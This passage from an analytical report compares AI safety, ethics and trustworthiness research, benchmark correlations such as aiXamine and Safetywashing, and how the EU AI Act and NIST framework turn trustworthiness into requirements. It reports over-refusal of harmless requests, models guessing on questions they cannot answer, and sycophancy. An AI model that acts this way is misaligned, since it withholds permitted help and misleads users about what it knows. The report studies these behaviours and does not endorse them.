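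The second proposal is for joint venues. Roytburg and Miller praise IASEAI, where they published the final version of their study, but point out that even its call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want joint tracks, mixed review panels and events that require technical and social scientists to write papers together.

Publishing at the same conferences clearly isn't enough to bring the two fields together. Silva and Oduro found that 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers already appeared at the same seven mainstream conferences. Those conferences also publish a rather selective range of ethics work. At two of the largest, NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of it was about privacy, whereas AIES and FAccT had much more on governance, accountability and public participation. Some of Bo and colleagues' interviewees were lukewarm about IASEAI. One said that "the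 safety groups have money and presence", and another that the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". These are only two people's views of one conference, but they are what one would expect if the better-funded side has more influence.

Requiring safety and ethics researchers to co-author papers would lower the measured homophily, but it might do little else, because adding a colleague's name is easier than learning their subject. Review panels drawn from both fields look more promising, because reviewers decide whose evidence is good enough to publish.

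The last proposal is to combine methods. Ethics auditors could use safety researchers' tools for looking inside models. Safety researchers could use participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help to shape it, to find out which human values a model should follow. This has begun in a small way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that both fields use autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. Ethics researchers use them to find bias in what a model has learned, and safety researchers use them to pick out the concepts it uses.

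Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want safety and ethics researchers to work together on particular problems, such as what can be concluded from a benchmark score or how several AI systems might fail at once. They leave open whether the two communities or their philosophies should ever merge. Their approach is probably more useful than a merger for deciding whether one team could do the work, because it produces tasks that somebody can assign.

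Safety researchers may find it harder to borrow methods from ethics than the reverse, because research with people takes time and money. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper cost less than $1,000. Across the whole survey, lack of time and money were the biggest obstacles to research with people, well ahead of doubts about its usefulness. A funder who wanted safety researchers to adopt these methods could probably achieve more by paying for participants than by founding another conference.

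## Whether the desired properties improve together

Two research communities that rarely interact could still be improving the same models in the same ways. If the three labels refer to one need, a developer who meets it should produce a model that is robust, fair, private and truthful. Models that do well on one of these properties should then tend to do well on the others.

Researchers usually check this with a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two tests. It is +1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose models P, Q, R and S score 90, 80, 60 and 50 on robustness, and 80, 90, 50 and 60 on privacy. P comes first on robustness and second on privacy, and each of the others also moves by one place. With *n* models and a difference in rank of *d* for each,

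ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.6.

High correlations among the properties would support the idea of one need. Correlations near zero would count against it, because a developer could not infer progress on one property from progress on another, and negative correlations would count against it more strongly. However, two properties may be highly correlated only because both depend on general ability, since bigger and better-trained models do better on almost every test.

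### What an average hides

Suppose model A scores 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40 on robustness, privacy, truthfulness and fairness, while model B scores 0.80 on all four. A's mean is 0.81 and B's is 0.80, so a buyer who goes by the average picks A. A buyer who insists on at least 0.60 for every property picks B. If the properties rose and fell together, models like A would be rare and choosing by the average would do little harm.

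A model can have a higher average score than another but do much worse on one property. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests covering nine properties on 121 language models, none of them among the newest. GPT-4o came seventh with an average of 78.0 out of 100, and Grok 4 came twelfth with 76.0. But GPT-4o scored only 51.4 on resisting jailbreaks, while Grok 4's lowest score was 61.5, for fairness. If models had to score at least 60 on every property, Grok 4 would pass and GPT-4o would fail.

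A model's ranking also depends on how the scores are weighted. Deniz and colleagues reweighted the nine scores for six kinds of user, such as a hospital that cares most about avoiding made-up facts and protecting privacy, or a programmer who cares most about secure code. Among the top 15 models, GPT-4o moved by 13 places between its best and worst weighting. The broad tiers stayed fairly stable, so an average can probably separate good models from poor ones, but it is a bad guide to choosing among the good ones for a particular job.

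Leading models show the same problem. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index, in which not guessing counts for 5% of the score. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall. Yet at its maximum effort setting, it guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. If it got 60 out of 100 questions right, for example, it would answer about 24 incorrectly and admit that it did not know the other 16.

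Assuming that the index subtracts the guessing rate from 100, a model that stopped guessing would gain only about three points. That is acceptable in an index of capability, but a hospital shouldn't read second place as a sign that the model avoids guessing.

A low guessing rate is no guarantee of a useful model either. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page has listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as the best on this measure, with a rate of 1%, while the highest accuracy, 67%, belonged to Claude Fable 5.1. A model can avoid nearly all wrong answers by declining nearly all questions. Still, developers can cut guessing without giving up knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at no cost in accuracy. (The firm has since revised the questions, so the later 59% is not strictly comparable.)

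### Changing one property and measuring the rest

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers alter a model and then test several properties. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports an early experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the kind of answer that people prefer when they compare two. The researchers used four models of up to seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied two versions of RLHF separately to the resulting model.

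| Property | Test | Average change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognising 983 wrong actions as wrong | 31% better |
| Toxicity | The worst of five continuations of a provocative text | Almost none |
| Privacy | Keeping personal details that a user had just asked it to protect | 12% more leakage |
| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions that tempt people into common errors | 25% worse |
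| Stereotypes | Agreeing with 1,152 biased statements | 150% more bias |

The percentages are relative changes. On ethics, for example, the models missed 56.8% of the wrong actions at first and about 39% afterwards. On stereotypes, they agreed with fewer than 40% of the statements at first and more than 80% afterwards.

Those two results may have a single cause. The ethics test asked whether actions went against human morality, and all of them did, so the right answer was always yes. The stereotype test asked whether the model agreed with stereotypes, and yes always counted as bias. A model that had merely learned to say yes more often would therefore look both more ethical and more prejudiced. Li and colleagues suspect that a similar tendency, agreeing with the user, explains the rise in bias. It could also explain the higher ethics score, though they do not make that claim.

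Most of the loss of truthfulness and the rise in bias appeared when the models learned to imitate preferred answers, while most of the extra privacy leakage appeared during the RLHF that followed. Li and colleagues expected larger models to behave similarly but did not test any, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

Later studies deliberately changed one property. *The Tug of War Within* (2024) found that training a model to be more aware of privacy made it much less aware of fairness. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that making models more factually accurate often made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. It attributes this to parts of the model that handle both made-up facts and refusals, so adjusting one disturbs the other.

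*SteeringSafety* (2025) reports less consistent results from experiments with steering, which means altering a model's internal signals while it runs. Suppressing refusals made models more sycophantic. Steering them away from made-up facts usually had few side effects, but in two small models one version caused large swings in implicit bias and political views. In another model, reducing implicit bias could make explicit bias worse, so even fairness may be too broad to treat as a single target.

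Both papers on pairs of properties also propose a fix. *The Tug of War Within* proposes suppressing the neurons tied to both fairness and privacy, which raised one model's fairness awareness by 12.2% and its privacy awareness by 14.0%. The other paper separates the features for refusal from those for made-up facts and protects the refusal features during further training. These trade-offs seem to come from imprecise methods, and developers who know about the trade-offs can probably reduce them.

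Developers can only do that if they test for side effects, though. Deniz and colleagues compared models before and after distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. One recipe cut a model's robustness to adversarial wording from 56.9 to 2.6 but preserved much of its apparent ability, so a team that looked only at general ability would have missed the drop. A different recipe lowered robustness moderately in one base model and raised it in another.

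Some conflicts arise when data is collected, before any model is trained. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of systems that suggest products or films, argues that making recommendations fairer often requires more detailed information about users, which raises the risk of leaks. The survey gives no measurements of this effect. The bank in the earlier example would face the same problem, because it has to know which applicants are women to compare approval rates for men and women. Better training methods would not remove that need, although the bank could limit who sees the data.

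### Comparing finished models

Deniz and colleagues also calculated how the nine properties correlate across their models. Some correlate strongly, such as robustness to adversarial wording with robustness to unfamiliar styles of text (0.75), and avoiding made-up facts with writing secure code (0.73). An engineer who improved one property in either pair could reasonably hope that the other would improve too.

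Models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to do worse at answering harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39. Claude 3.5, for example, scored 99.3 for handling harmful requests safely but refused about one in three harmless requests. However, the correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variation (0.39² = 0.15), and GPT-5 scored 90.2 on jailbreaks and 87.9 on harmless requests. Deniz and colleagues therefore overstate the trade-off, which they call a "safety tax", when they write that it forces companies to choose between protection and usefulness.

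Privacy was only weakly correlated with most of the other properties. The correlations averaged 0.13 in absolute value, and six of the eight were not statistically significant. The clearest exception was the safe handling of harmful requests, at 0.38. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the overall score rose by almost four points while the privacy score fell by nearly 22. Newer Llama and Qwen models also scored lower on privacy than older ones, but Grok 4 scored slightly higher than Grok 3.

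This looks like good evidence against one need, because a company that worked on everything else would apparently get very little privacy as a by-product. But many of the 121 models are close relatives, such as the several sizes of Qwen3.5, so they provide fewer than 121 independent comparisons. The privacy score also averages four tests, including two that measure rather different things: whether a model reproduces email addresses from its training data and whether it judges privacy dilemmas as people do.

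Benchmark names may also mislead. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. Tests of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge ranked the models in similar ways. Bias tests often did not agree with each other, nor did refusal tests, and some of the correlations were negative.

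In one analysis, benchmarks that shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice, resembled each other more than benchmarks that shared a concept did. Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for new models, correlated more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together and the model is asked who is strong, but the passage doesn't include that information. A model might pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

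Weak measurement can make related properties look unrelated. If the true correlation between fairness and privacy were 0.8, but half of the variation in each test's scores were noise, the observed correlation would be only 0.4. Desai and colleagues don't attribute every disagreement between tests to flaws in the tests, since bias may be several different properties. Either way, a correlation of 0.1 between "fairness" and "privacy" depends partly on which two tests were used.

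### The safetywashing test

General ability is the other complication, and Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, built a test for it. Safetywashing means presenting gains in general capability, or other ordinary work, as progress on safety. Their test has four steps:

1. Run 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put the scores in a table with one row per model.
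2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores vary more.
3. Find the weighting of the columns that spreads the models out most, known as the first principal component. Each model's weighted total is its capability score.
4. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher means safer, and calculate the rank correlation with the capability score.

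If there were only two ability benchmarks and their scores tended to rise together, each would get a weight of about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would have a capability score of 1.41, and a model one standard deviation above average on one and one below on the other would score 0. With the 12 benchmarks actually used, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.

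A high correlation in the last step suggests that the safety benchmark mostly ranks models by general ability and so adds little information. For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on oversight) | 0.89 |
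| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Finds the answer when the text supplies it | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 |
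| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate closely with general capability. They suggest this may be a case of the jangle fallacy, with "safety" used as a second name for capability. A company could then train a larger model, report a better score on TruthfulQA, one of these benchmarks, and advertise it as progress on safety.

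The two halves of BBQ gave opposite results, so a buyer cannot tell from the word "bias" on a benchmark which kind it measures. Two measures of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, also gave different results. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, but the first gets a Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the second gets 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. In language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, against 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

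One objection is that more capable models may be safer in some ways. A medical model that knows more will recommend fewer dangerous doses. A safety benchmark that counted those doses would probably correlate strongly with capability, but it would still measure something that matters to patients.

Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They argue that a property which improves with capability will improve anyway as companies build better models, so safety researchers should work on problems that will persist. They add that overall risk may not fall, since the same progress gives models more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Their argument is a sensible guide to what research to fund next, but it does not help a hospital choose a model today. The hospital needs to know how often each model recommends a dangerous dose, whatever the reason.

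The weapons benchmark gives companies a sound incentive but adds rather little information about how models compare. Ren and colleagues say that it is not prone to safetywashing, because a company cannot raise its score just by making a model more capable. But a correlation of −0.88 with capability is as informative as one of +0.88, so anyone who knew a model's capability score could predict its place on the weapons benchmark quite well. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out. Scores assigned at random would have a correlation of about zero.

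### What later studies found

Safety benchmarks that are not tied to capability still measure different things. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the data from *Safetywashing* to compare such benchmarks and found that many had very low correlations with each other. The exception was a group of three jailbreak tests, which agreed so clearly that the paper merges them into one score.

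*PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. The correlation between avoiding such behaviour and a popular measure of general ability was about 0.10. This is close to no correlation, though the paper calls it mildly positive.

A study of seven models can easily find a trade-off that does not exist. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined whether tests of AI agents could stand in for one another. Among the first seven models they compared, those that rarely completed harmful tasks tended to be poor at recognising harmless behaviour. The correlation of −0.64 looked like another safety tax, but it was +0.02 with 18 models. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

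Capability can distort these tests in both directions. AgentHarm, the test of harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. The small Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, at 0.89. On R-Judge, where a model must spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. An even simpler way to score well is to always answer "unsafe". If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that does this scores 2π ÷ (1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

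Ren and colleagues had found that more capable models resisted jailbreaks slightly less well. In newer evidence from 41 models, Wang and colleagues found that more capable ones resisted them somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.34, although the plausible range ran from 0.03 to 0.60. The two studies used different models, jailbreaks and measures of capability, so it is hard to say why they reached opposite results. The relation between safety and capability varies, probably with what developers have recently decided to work on.

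### From correlations to teams

Suppose models P and Q, from the example at the start, come from a rich developer and R and S from a poor one. Across all four models, robustness and privacy have a correlation of 0.6, but within each company, the more robust model is the less private one. The correlation appears because the rich company does better on both properties, possibly with a separate team for each. A manager at either company therefore couldn't rely on work on robustness to improve privacy as well.

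Experiments that change one model are therefore more useful to a company deciding how to organise its work than comparisons of many finished models, because they come closer to showing what else will change if the company makes a particular change. The comparisons do suggest that the effects depend on the company. Wang and colleagues still found sizeable differences in safety between developers after allowing for general ability, and Deniz and colleagues found that, in models above about four billion parameters, the method of safety training mattered more than size.

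A negative correlation between two properties is evidence that they are distinct, but it is also a reason to make decisions about them jointly. For example, if stricter refusals make a model turn away ordinary medical questions, two teams that are each responsible for a different score will keep undoing each other's work unless someone has the authority to settle the trade-off.

Independent properties do not necessarily need different people to work on them. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health. The signs need not go together, but one midwife can check all five in a minute. AI testing may be similar, since Deniz and colleagues run all 46 of their tests on one platform. The work of fixing problems is harder to combine. Deniz and colleagues suggest removing personal data before training to protect privacy, whereas excessive refusals come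 from the safety training that follows, and different people may handle each stage.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what responsible AI requires. None of the nine properties in *aiXamine* covers who is accountable for a failure, which depends on the organisation using the model rather than the model.

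## The European Commission's seven requirements and how they became law

Benchmarks leave out accountability, but the European guidelines of 2019 list it alongside robustness. Over the next few years, the European Union (EU) turned much of that list into law. Lawmakers had to decide what each item required, who had to comply, and what proof they had to provide.

### From four principles to seven requirements

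The High-Level Expert Group on AI defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but its guidelines cover only the last two, on the assumption that the law is obeyed. The group based the guidelines on four principles drawn from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, how it reached a decision.

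The group then turned the principles into seven requirements, which the European Commission summarises roughly as follows:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and somebody oversees the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: the developer protects personal data and controls its quality and who can see it.
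4. Transparency: people know when they are dealing with AI, can trace what it did, and get an explanation suited to them.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, disabled people can use it, and its makers involve those it affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits everyone, including future generations, and its makers consider its effects on the environment and other living beings.
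7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

The second requirement covers safety along with robustness, security and accuracy, and explainability is one part of the fourth. Governance is split among three requirements, with oversight arrangements in the first, data governance in the third, and auditing and redress in the seventh. A company with a safety team, an explainability team and a governance team could therefore have nobody working on the fifth or the sixth.

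There are seven requirements partly because of drafting choices. The group's first version, from December 2018, had ten and listed robustness and safety separately. By April 2019 it had merged those two, although no engineering finding in the meantime had shown that they were the same task.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis, describes the requirements as seven fields of study but uses one technique, the "shield", in two of them. A shield is a program that checks another program's choices and overrides any that would break a rule. One of the thesis's shields stops a simulated car from hitting other road users, and another keeps a series of decisions fair between groups while interfering as little as possible. One researcher can therefore build both, but while nearly everyone agrees on the car's rule, somebody has to choose a measure of fairness before the second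 shield can be used.

### Human oversight, from principle to proof

Human oversight is a good requirement to trace because it kept much of its wording at each step. It starts from the principle of respect for human autonomy, which says that people who deal with AI should keep control over their own lives. The first of the seven requirements makes this more specific by naming three arrangements, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) defines. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision. A human on the loop can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in use. A human in command decides when and how to use the system, and whether to use it at all. In the earlier bank example, these might be a loan officer who can reverse any refusal, an analyst who watches the monthly approval rates, and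 a board that can scrap the model.

The assessment list turns these arrangements into questions for organisations to ask themselves. Have the people in charge of oversight had specific training? Can they detect harmful effects and respond? Is there a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation? Other questions cover whether users might rely on the system too much, or become attached or addicted to it.

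The group revised the list after a pilot that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies, but kept it voluntary. Organisations can pick the questions that suit them, nobody checks the answers, and the group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. The group recommends that a mixed team fill in the list, which might include developers, data scientists, lawyers, buyers, managers and the staff who will use the system.

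The EU then adopted binding rules in the AI Act of 2024. Most governments had instead produced guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. Most of the Act's obligations apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit.

*Article 14* requires providers, the firms that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or similar control. The question about over-reliance became a duty to help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends. The questions about attachment and addiction have no counterpart in Article 14.

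Under the article, the provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out. For systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written a guide of more than 30 pages to this article.

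Article 14 still leaves open how good the oversight has to be. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 refusals, of which 20 are wrong. She is trained, sees the reasons for each refusal and can reverse any of them with one click, yet she reverses only two of the wrong ones. An inspector who checks only for training, explanations and an override would find all three in place and miss the 18 wrong refusals she let stand. An engineer with a checklist can do that inspection, but measuring how many mistakes loan officers catch requires an experiment on them, which is closer to psychology.

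EU lawmakers leave such gaps on purpose. The European Ombudsman explains that since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing the standards for AI. They plan an "AI trustworthiness framework" whose first part covers human oversight, logging and transparency, and whose second part covers accuracy and robustness. Separate standards are to cover bias, data quality, risk management and cybersecurity.

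"Trustworthiness" in that standard's title covers five topics, not including fairness. Once the standard is published, a lender could truthfully say it meets the European trustworthiness standard without ever having compared approval rates for men and women.

In the last step, the provider shows that its system meets the Act's requirements. If it follows a harmonised standard, it gets a "presumption of conformity": regulators assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Under *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), this applies only after the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. A provider can also show compliance in another way, but then it has to provide all the evidence itself. The provider assesses the system, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

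For most stand-alone systems, including credit scoring, the provider does this assessment without an outside body. A bank that builds its own model therefore certifies its own human oversight, though regulators can inspect it later.

### Which requirements became binding

The core requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15. They do not match the seven requirements one to one.

| Requirement of 2019 | Main articles | What binds providers of high-risk systems |
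|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 | Oversight, but little on attachment or addiction |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Data quality and management (privacy was already law) |
| Transparency | 11, 12, 13 | Technical documents, logs and instructions for deployers |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 | Checks for bias in data, but no general duty to involve the people affected |
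| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Very little; voluntary codes of conduct cover some of it |
| Accountability | 9, 11, 12, and 17 on quality management | Records and internal controls; redress comes mostly from other provisions and laws |

Article 9 best supports the view that the labels name one need. It requires a single process for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the same file has to cover both a braking failure and a discriminatory refusal. The evidence for each would still come from different tests.

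The audience for explainability changed when the requirement became law. Article 13 covers information for deployers, so it serves the bank rather than the applicant. A refused applicant has a separate right, under Article 86, to a clear explanation from the bank of the system's role in the decision. A provider that wrote excellent technical instructions would meet its duty under Article 13 but contribute only a little to the explanation the bank owes the applicant.

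The AI Act covers the sixth requirement, societal and environmental well-being, least. It encourages voluntary codes on environmental sustainability and makes developers of general-purpose models document their energy use, but none of Articles 9 to 15 covers a system's effect on jobs, democracy or future generations. One reason is that these effects are harder to measure in advance than a system's accuracy. A provider can test how accurate a CV filter is before selling it, but the filter's effect on employment depends on how many firms buy one and what they do with their recruiters. Another reason is that a duty to protect jobs would be much harder to pass than a duty to keep logs.

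AI safety in the narrow sense is also mostly outside these articles. Although the Act is a single statute for "trustworthy" AI, it deals with this kind of safety in a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include loss of control. According to the law firm Cooley, the obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, whereas national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

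The meaning of "safety" has since narrowed in another part of the Act. An AI system can count as high-risk because it is a "safety component" of a product such as a medical device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, limits safety functions to preventing or reducing risks to the health and safety of people or property. A system meant only for convenience or efficiency therefore has no safety function. This is how engineers use the word "safety", and it does not cover discrimination.

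The same regulation deals with the conflict between fairness and privacy that the bank faced over data on its applicants' sex. Privacy law normally stops companies from using more sensitive data, such as ethnicity, but the amended Act lets them use it to detect and correct bias. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they may do so only if it is "strictly necessary", synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and they delete the data afterwards. The Commission had proposed that the use need only be necessary, but the Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states) made the test stricter.

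Legislators had to decide how much privacy to give up for greater fairness, a question that neither a privacy specialist nor a fairness specialist could have settled alone. The legislators' decision is now binding on specialists in both fields.

### Dates and missing standards

The high-risk requirements do not yet apply. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed their start date. For stand-alone systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the underlying obligations, such as risk management and technical documentation, have not changed.

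The European Union attributed the delay partly to late standards and late preparations by national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission had wanted the rules to apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Companies therefore know when the rules begin, but not whether every standard will exist by then.

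The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers quality management under Article 17, so it concerns company governance, specifically how a provider organises its controls, documents and responsibilities. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which overstates its reach. A firm could follow it closely and still have no agreed way to show that its model is accurate enough or that its overseers notice mistakes.

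It was the first standard published in support of the Act, so the trustworthiness framework had not appeared by the end of July. The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, more than eight months late, and was listed for publication on 12 January 2027. A separate working group is drafting it, which suggests that the standards bodies regard cybersecurity as specialist work.

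The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each published standard against the Act before submitting its reference to the Official Journal. Until the reference appears there, following the standard may be good practice but gives no presumption of conformity. This applies to EN 18286 too, although CEN-CENELEC already calls it "harmonized".

The standards bodies have also changed their procedure to save time. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive response in the comment stage skips the formal vote, and the drafters deal with the comments in the next version. The standards bodies describe this as exceptional and temporary. It probably saves months, but they may publish a draft even after a critic finds a serious flaw in it, and companies may build to the first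 version while the committee prepares the second.

The delay matters beyond the new dates because of a rule for systems already on the market. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. A credit-scoring system that reaches the market in November 2027 with poor oversight arrangements could therefore still be on sale, unaltered, in 2031. It is hard to guess how many providers will use this rule, since most AI products change often and a significant redesign triggers the full requirements.

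### Was "trustworthy AI" a useful name for policy?

The term "trustworthy AI" brought together three traditions that had little to do with one another. Human-rights lawyers start from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, ethicists from principles such as autonomy, and product-safety officials from the tests that a toy or a lift must pass before anyone can sell it. The term let all three work on the same document, and the AI Act still draws on each of them. Its aims include protecting rights, its requirements are based on ethical principles, and it uses the CE mark from product-safety law.

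The methods of product safety do not transfer easily to rights. A laboratory can measure how hot a toaster's casing gets and compare the result with a limit. No similar limit exists for how many more women than men a lender may wrongly refuse. If a standards committee sets one, it makes a decision about equality that people usually expect from a parliament or a court. If it sets none, the provider decides. Purely technical limits are also harder to write for AI than for toasters. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, name random behaviour and dependence on data among the reasons, since a system can give two answers to the same question and perform differently when the data changes.

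The sharpest criticism came from Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the expert group's 52 members. On the day of the launch, he wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the guidelines were lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague. He argued that they ignored long-term risks and that "trustworthy AI" was a marketing story invented by industry. He counted four ethicists in the group.

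Metzinger and a colleague, Urs Bergmann, had spent months drafting "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never permit. These included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people can no longer understand or control. By Metzinger's account, the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, asked them to remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing "red lines" as well, and the published text uses "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called this "ethics washing", in which companies or governments hold debates about ethics to delay or replace binding rules.

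This is one participant's angry account, although the published text does show the change of wording. As a prediction, it was only moderately accurate. The AI Act contains red lines, which it calls prohibited practices, but they cover only one of Metzinger's three examples, social scoring. The Act excludes military systems, so it does not address autonomous weapons, and it sets requirements for systems that people cannot understand rather than banning them. Cooley reports that the 2026 amendments added bans on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, effective from 2 December 2026. Ethics guidelines evidently did not prevent binding law in this case, and may have prepared the way for it. Metzinger himself conceded that the guidelines were the best in the world at the time.

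His other objection, that only people can be trustworthy, is similar to the category-mistake argument that Ryan later made. Both arguments are about the name "trustworthy AI" rather than the seven requirements.

Eugenia Stamboliev and Tim Christiaens make a more theoretical criticism in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (2024). They borrow the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an "empty signifier", a word open enough for groups with different demands to unite behind it. They accept that such openness is useful, because it got industry, ethicists and regulators to work on a common framework. But after a close reading of the guidelines, they conclude that the demands of industry prevail over those of ethics.

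One reply to the charge that "trustworthy AI" is an empty term is that its requirements became more specific when they became law. Article 14 of the AI Act, which developed from "human agency and oversight", includes a stop button, a duty to address automation bias and a two-person rule. A company that breaks these rules once they apply can be fined, which the 2019 text gave no indication of. The published lists also make the term easier to criticise than most rival terms, because anyone can point to a requirement that has been dropped.

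The history of the sixth requirement supports Stamboliev and Christiaens's argument, though. Lawmakers mostly set binding rules for what a firm can document about its own product, and made it voluntary to consider whether society is better off with the product at all. They also let most providers of stand-alone systems assess themselves. But industry lobbied for lighter rules throughout and still ended up with duties on bias and oversight. The EU regulates AI systems rather than the term "trustworthy AI", so nothing in Article 14 stops a company from applying the term to any product.

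## NIST's risk management and how it differs from the European approach

American companies can also call any product trustworthy. The main federal guidance on what the word should mean is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the OECD's policy database lists as voluntary and non-binding under *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The framework stems from a 2020 act of Congress, and NIST published it after three workshops and two public drafts, while the European AI Act was still a proposal. It sets out a method for finding and handling the risks of AI systems, but leaves nearly every decision about those risks to the organisation that uses it.

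### Risk and how much of it to accept

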